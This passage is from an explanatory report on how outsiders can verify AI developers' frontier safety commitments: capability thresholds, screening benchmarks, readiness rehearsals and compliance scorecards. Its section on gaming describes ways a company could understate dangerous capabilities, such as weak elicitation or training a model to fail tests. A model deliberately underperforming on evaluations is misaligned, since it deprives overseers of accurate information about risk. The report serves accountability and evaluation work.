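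The company publishes its scores whenever it releases a model. It also works out how its scores rise with training compute, and forecasts how much compute would take a model past a ceiling. Suppose the hypothetical company's newest model, trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, scores 48 percent on a biology test with a ceiling of 60 percent, and that each doubling of compute has added about 6 points. Two more doublings would bring a model to the ceiling:

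3 × 10^25 × 2^2 = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

If the company plans to train at that scale in a year, it knows how long it has to prepare. Better training methods could bring a model to the ceiling sooner, but anyone can later compare the forecast with the score the company gets. METR has kept the idea for stronger developers too, in a later example framework (METR, 2025) that has a section for estimated timelines to higher tiers of risk.

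Every three to six months, the company gives its scores and forecasts to an outside auditor. When a model reaches a ceiling, a named person or team tells the chief executive, the auditor and the rest of the company that the fuller duties now apply. An outsider with the published scores can tell when those duties should have started, because nobody first has to decide that the model is dangerous.

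Under the fuller duties, the company identifies tasks that any dangerous model would have to be able to do, then tries hard to get its own model to do them, using the fine-tuning and tools that someone who stole the weights might use. An internal committee and an outside organization review the results and decide which abilities they can rule out. For any they cannot, the company installs safeguards or halts development. It also halts development if it cannot confirm, within four weeks of starting the evaluation, that its security is good enough. It repeats the process at least every six months, and an outside organization audits its compliance every year.

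As with other easy tests, a low score is more informative than a high one, provided the company tried to get the model to perform as well as it could.

The ceilings are tied to a fixed date, early 2024, so a company cannot stay below them merely because its rivals improve, as it can under the strict reading of the Seoul scope clause. The fixed date also makes the template dated. Mistral Large 4 scores higher than any sensible ceiling would allow on Cybench, one of the tests METR suggests for hacking. A company like Mistral that adopted the template today would have to take on the fuller duties at once or choose harder tests and higher ceilings. Higher ceilings are reasonable only if outside testers have examined models that score near them and found those models safe.

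The template also lets a company change its tests and ceilings. A committee must approve a change at least two weeks in advance, but the company does not have to tell the public until the change takes effect. An outsider should therefore keep a dated copy of the ceilings and compare new models with both the old and the current ceilings.

### Microsoft's two-stage test

Microsoft screens many models and assesses a few in depth. Under the February 2026 version of its framework, it screens every model covered by the frontier rules in laws such as the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. It also screens any model, its own or another company's, that it has fine-tuned using more than a third of the original model's training compute. If Microsoft doesn't know how much compute went into another company's model, it sets the threshold at a third of 10^25 FLOP.

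The screening consists of benchmarks for six general abilities that Microsoft regards as precursors of dangerous ones:

- general reasoning;
- scientific and mathematical reasoning;
- reasoning over long inputs;
- spatial understanding;
- autonomy, planning and the use of tools;
- advanced software engineering.

Microsoft runs the screening during pretraining (the first and largest phase of training), after pretraining, after post-training (the later phase that shapes how a model behaves) and before deployment. The early tests let Microsoft pause before it finishes building a dangerous model. It repeats the screening at least every six months, because new tools and fine-tuning can make an existing model more capable.

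A model that shows "frontier capabilities" goes on to the deeper assessment. Testers try to draw out its full ability in each dangerous area, with as much effort as a realistic attacker could make. They record their assumptions, their methods and any doubts about whether the tests are valid. Outside experts may run tests themselves or review Microsoft's, and staff independent of the development team decide when to involve them. The model then receives a rating of low, medium, high or critical, before any safeguards are applied.

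An outsider would have most trouble checking the step between the two stages. METR's template makes the trigger a number, but Microsoft's framework gives no score at which a model counts as showing frontier capabilities. Microsoft also screens models only with benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70 percent. This keeps the tests informative about the leaders but can hide a follower's progress. Suppose one of Microsoft's models scores 40 percent on a benchmark and its successor scores 65 percent. By then the leaders have passed 70 percent, and Microsoft has moved to a harder benchmark, on which the successor scores 20 percent. Someone who saw only the scores of 40 and 20 would conclude that the models were getting weaker.

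Microsoft promises to publish each model's risk classification, though it may withhold dangerous or commercially sensitive details. Its documentation for the two models it released in June and July 2026 included no classification. A dated line in each model card stating the outcome of the screening would show whether the model had needed a deeper assessment, without revealing anything useful to criminals.

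Microsoft's autonomy scale is the easiest of its scales for an outsider to apply, because it rates models by how long their tasks would take a person. A model rates low if it can complete a few basic tasks, including programming tasks that take a person less than an hour. It rates medium if it can do a few hours' work but needs a person to fix complex errors, and high if it can do several days' work and fix such errors itself. Anyone with access to the model could test it on tasks of known length. Microsoft has not yet set levels for loss of control or harmful manipulation, so nobody can say how far a model is below a threshold for those risks.

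### Simpler triggers at Magic, Naver and G42

Magic uses a single test score as its trigger, according to the text that METR quotes. If a model scores above 50 percent on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, at the end of a training run, Magic must add a full system of dangerous-capability tests and planned safeguards to its policy before it releases the model or develops it much further. If the tests are not ready, Magic halts development. METR's template lists a score of 48.8 percent for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of mid-2024, so the trigger is close to that model's level.

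Magic's policy sets a clear numerical threshold, but a model's score depends on which problems a tester uses. METR's figure for Claude covers problems from a two-month period in 2024, while the quoted part of Magic's policy doesn't specify a period. A programming score is also poor evidence about biological weapons, one of the dangers that the policy covers. The threshold can also apply to a model that Magic never releases. The company's board receives the scores every quarter, but an outsider would have to rely on Magic to report them.

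Naver (2024) planned to assess its frontier models for loss of control every three months, or sooner if performance rose sixfold. An outsider could check the three-month interval by looking for four dated results a year. The sixfold trigger is harder to apply, since a test score of 20 percent cannot rise sixfold. Naver suggested computing power as an indicator, by which a company that had used 3 × 10^25 FLOP would reassess at 1.8 × 10^26. The schedule covered only models with the highest capabilities now or in the near future. Naver set no evaluation cycle for the class below, so a developer using this scheme could avoid the schedule by placing its models in that class.

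Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026) omits the schedule and concentrates on services such as search and shopping. The amount of checking depends on whether a service operates in a high-risk area, how widely people use it and how much harm it could do. Edaily, a South Korean news outlet, reports that Naver moved from a single standard centered on performance to one that includes context. That may protect shoppers better, because the same model can be harmless in one service and harmful in another. But an outsider can no longer count missed quarterly tests, and the framework doesn't require Naver to test more at any level of model ability. It also doesn't mention biochemical weapons, which the 2024 version used as its example of misuse.

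G42 compares its models with ones that others have already tested. If its model scores lower on relevant public benchmarks than another company's model that is definitely below a threshold, G42 presumes its own model is too. If these preliminary tests cannot rule out a dangerous ability, G42 runs in-depth tests. Comparisons with previously evaluated models are common in the industry, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025).

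Comparing a model's scores with those of a reference model takes little work and suits a developer behind the frontier, but testers must have cleared the reference model. The newest leading models no longer qualify in some domains, since Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed its level 3 protections. Once G42's model outscores the last cleared one, G42 can no longer rely on the comparison and has to do its own testing. An outsider can repeat the comparison if G42 names the reference model, the tests and both scores.

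| Framework | What leads to fuller testing | What an outsider needs to check it |
|---|---|---|
| METR's template | Any score that reaches its ceiling, or special training on chemical or biological data | The ceilings, the scores and a description of the training data |
| Microsoft, 2026 | "Frontier capabilities" on tests of six general abilities | The scores and the level that counts as frontier |
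| Magic | More than 50 percent on LiveCodeBench | Scores for unreleased models and the set of problems used |
| Naver, 2024 | Three months, or a sixfold rise in performance | Dated results and the measure of performance |
| Naver, 2026 | The service's area of use, reach and likely impact | Naver's assessment of each service |
| G42 | Preliminary tests that cannot rule out a dangerous ability | The reference model and both sets of scores |

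### Could the company act if a model crossed a threshold?

A company can report its scores honestly and still be unable to do what it promised. An outsider can check for this years before the company reaches a threshold, starting with whether the promised safeguards exist.

Suppose a company has promised to filter out help with biological weapons once a model can give it. An auditor could ask the company to block a harmless topic, such as cheese-making, on its current model, then pay people to try to get around the filter. This would show whether the company has a working filter and staff who can operate it, although a filter for weapons would face more determined attackers.

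Documents can also show that a safeguard is not ready. Microsoft lists encrypted weights, restricted access and simulated thefts among its protections for models rated high. For models rated critical, it acknowledges that security practices need more work and investment. An outsider should record those protections as unfinished and ask when they will be ready.

G42 has published a timetable that makes its adherence easier to assess. It gave itself six months to set up governance and basic security, and another six to expand safeguards, adversarial testing and monitoring. G42 announced its framework on 6 February 2025 (Aletihad, *G42 publishes its Frontier AI Safety Framework*, 2025). If the timetable began then, both phases should have ended by February 2026. An outsider can ask for evidence that each phase was completed, even if no G42 model has come near a threshold.

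The next check is a rehearsal, which Anthropic promised in an earlier version of its policy, quoted by METR. The policy covered exercises for emergencies such as pausing training when a model reaches a threshold, a security incident involving the weights, and a severe jailbreak. A developer behind the frontier could hold the first exercise without having a dangerous model. An auditor would give the testing team a made-up result above the threshold, then record who heard about it, how long the company took to stop the release, and whether the safeguards took effect. Failure would be strong evidence that the company is unprepared, but success would be weaker evidence of how it would act in a real case, because everyone involved knows that no revenue is at stake.

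An outsider also needs to know who can stop a release, and the frameworks differ on this:

- At Cohere, the chief executive has given the final decision to the chief scientist.
- At Amazon, senior leaders decide. A result above a threshold goes to the executive in charge of developing the model, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers.
- At Microsoft, the executives responsible for AI governance decide, or people they appoint.
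- At Naver, the board has the final say.

Microsoft's arrangement looks safer on paper than Amazon's, because an executive who is also responsible for launching the product has a reason to approve it. Better evidence would be a documented case of the responsible person delaying a launch that the product team wanted.

G42's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) shows why an organization chart may not be enough to assess adherence. One committee can halt projects in extreme cases, another approves frontier and sensitive uses, and a separate team signs off on projects after hearing from both. G42 does not explain whose view prevails if they disagree. In October 2025, eight months after the framework came out, its highest oversight council had terms of reference and was "ready to actively engage". G42 also wrote that it "will conduct" annual external audits. Describing the audits as still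 to come was not a breach, since the framework's first year had not ended, but by December 2026 outsiders could reasonably ask for the date and findings of the first audit.

### A scorecard for the hypothetical company

An outsider can give each of the hypothetical company's duties one of four marks. "Kept" and "broken" need evidence. "Not yet tested" means the duty's condition has never arisen, and "not observable" means the duty is in force but outsiders cannot see whether the company performs it. The entries below are invented.

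| Duty | Type | Evidence | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework with thresholds by February 2025 | Standing | A dated document | Kept |
| Test every new model before release | Standing | Reports from the outside testers | Kept |
| Publish scores with every release | Standing | No scores for one of the last three models | Broken |
| Repeat the tests every six months | Standing | A gap of eight months in 2026 | Broken |
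| Describe safeguards in advance | Standing | A section of the framework | Kept |
| Name the person who can stop a release | Standing | A section of the framework | Kept |
| Protect unreleased weights | Standing | The company publishes nothing about its security | Not observable |
| Add filters for dangerous topics | Threshold-triggered | No model has reached a threshold | Not yet tested |
| Strengthen security for the weights | Threshold-triggered | The same | Not yet tested |
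| Retest the model with safeguards on | Threshold-triggered | The same | Not yet tested |
| Notify the government | Threshold-triggered | The same | Not yet tested |
| Withhold the model if safeguards fail | Threshold-triggered | The same | Not yet tested |

The company has kept four of the six standing duties that outsiders can check. This figure should be reported separately, because outsiders cannot use it to predict what the company would do with a dangerous model.

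The scorecard should report the margin separately, with its uncertainty. The company's newest model scored 48 percent on the biology test, which has 200 questions and a ceiling of 60 percent. With that many questions, the usual 95 percent range for chance variation is

±1.96 × √(0.48 × 0.52 / 200) ≈ ±7 percentage points,

or from 41 to 55 percent. Suppose that better prompts and tools might add anything up to 8 points. The model's full ability could then correspond to a score between 41 and 63 percent, so it could be 19 points below the ceiling or 3 points above it. An honest entry would read "12 points below the ceiling as tested, but possibly above it". Four times as many questions would halve the chance variation and bring the top of the range down to about 59.5 percent. Better elicitation would probably be a wiser use of the money, because it accounts for more of the doubt. The model's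 margin below the capability threshold itself, which nobody can express in points, should be larger, provided that the company set the ceiling low enough.

Readiness needs its own entry. In this example, the company's filter blocked most attempts in the cheese-making trial, but in the rehearsal the release went ahead for nine days because the testing team did not know whom to tell. The company would have time to fix that if its model were well below the ceiling, but the failure is urgent because the model may already be above it.

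The marks also change how the company compares with others. The next table adds two invented companies, a leader whose models have reached thresholds and a rival that is as far behind as the hypothetical company but publishes almost nothing. All three have the same twelve duties.

| | Leader | Hypothetical company | Quiet rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Broken | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Not yet tested | 0 | 5 | 5 |
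| Not observable | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Score if every duty without a known breach counts as kept | 75% (9 of 12) | 83% (10 of 12) | 92% (11 of 12) |
| Score if "not yet tested" no longer counts | 75% (9 of 12) | 71% (5 of 7) | 86% (6 of 7) |
| Score if "not observable" no longer counts either | 75% (9 of 12) | 67% (4 of 6) | 50% (1 of 2) |

If a lack of known breaches counts as success, the hypothetical company ranks second, ahead of the leader, because it gets credit for five duties it has never had to perform. Without that credit, it falls to third. The quiet rival still ranks first at that point, but it drops to last if silence also stops counting as success.

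The final row is the fairest of the three, but it can still mislead. The quiet rival's 50 percent is based on only two duties, so readers should see the counts as well as the percentage. The row also weights all duties equally, although releasing a dangerous model without safeguards is far worse than testing one two months late. If one of the leader's three breaches was such a release, its first place would offer little reassurance.

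### Cost, gaming and secrecy

A small developer might object that it cannot afford regular benchmarks and outside reviews. Suppose that every three months the hypothetical company spends $50,000 on benchmarks and $100,000 on an outside review. That comes to $600,000 a year, or 0.1 percent of its $600 million revenue. For a startup with $5 million in revenue, the same program would take 12 percent.

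Regulators and developers have already found ways to make testing cheaper. The EU's Code of Practice lets companies use lighter tests, such as automated ones, at set points between full assessments, and G42's comparisons rely partly on tests that others have paid for. The main expense comes when cheap tests can no longer show that a model is safe and the company needs something like Amazon's human uplift trial. If ceilings are low, harmless models will sometimes need such a trial too. A company could reasonably ask for public money to help pay for it, but would have a weaker case for skipping it, because by then nobody can say with confidence that the model is safe.

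The objection about gaming is more serious. Companies normally want high benchmark scores, but a company benefits from low scores on tests of dangerous abilities. It could test a version that refuses to answer, make little effort to elicit the model's abilities, or choose a test that misses what the model does well. The Frontier Model Forum treats as a key consideration validity, which means that an evaluation accurately measures the ability it is meant to measure. A company that benefits from a low score is badly placed to judge validity on its own.

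Ceilings on general ability are harder to game in this way, because a company that held down its scores in mathematics and programming would make its product look worse to customers. An auditor can also compare scores on general ability with scores on dangerous capabilities. If a new model is much better than its predecessor at science in general but worse at laboratory biology, the company should have to explain why. It may have removed dangerous material from the training data, which would be welcome, or it may have trained the model to fail the test.

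Keeping test questions private makes it harder to prepare a model for them. *ARC Prize Verified* describes the rules of one nonprofit, the ARC Prize Foundation, which accepts donations from some AI companies but gives sponsors no privileged access to its private test sets and does not withhold, edit or delay results at their request. The foundation does not test for weapons abilities, but a tester of dangerous abilities could adopt the same rules. That tester would also need a version of the model without filters or refusal training, which only the developer can supply if the weights are private.

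A company has good reason to withhold details of its security and detailed test results that could help criminals choose the best model for an attack. It can still publish the name of the test, the date, the ceiling and the score, and give the rest to an auditor. METR's template similarly lets companies redact their capability reports, which are otherwise due within two weeks of internal approval and commercial release. An auditor could also inspect the protection of the weights and publish only a verdict. The hypothetical company's rating would then change from "not observable" to "kept" or "broken", although the public would have to trust an auditor whom the company pays.

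### Who could do the checking now

An outsider needs no law or special access to check the standing duties that leave a public trace, such as publishing a framework or publishing scores when releasing a model. Watchdogs and researchers have already rated several companies this way.

The UK AI Security Institute argues that independent tests give a fuller picture of a model's abilities and safeguards than developers may get on their own. For margins, who can run these tests depends on how the company releases its models. Government institutes can test open-weight models without permission, as CAISI and AISI did with GLM-5.2. With closed models, testers need the developer's cooperation to do more than a paying customer can. METR and Nemesys have done such work for Amazon, so a company that wants an outside tester can find one. Naver works with South Korea's AI Safety Institute, which could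 be well placed to test its models.

Hardly anyone outside the companies is checking readiness. Six companies agreed under the White House accord to hire auditors, who could do this. The agreement, as Stan reports it, does not include Microsoft, Amazon, Naver or G42, so they would have to hire auditors voluntarily. In Europe, the Commission could use its existing powers to check. California's law relies on companies to disclose their practices and on government bodies to verify them, but *Trust but Verify*, by Singer and colleagues, concludes that the state still needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. If a closed developer sells in neither Europe nor California, its customers or investors would have to make an outside audit a condition of doing business.
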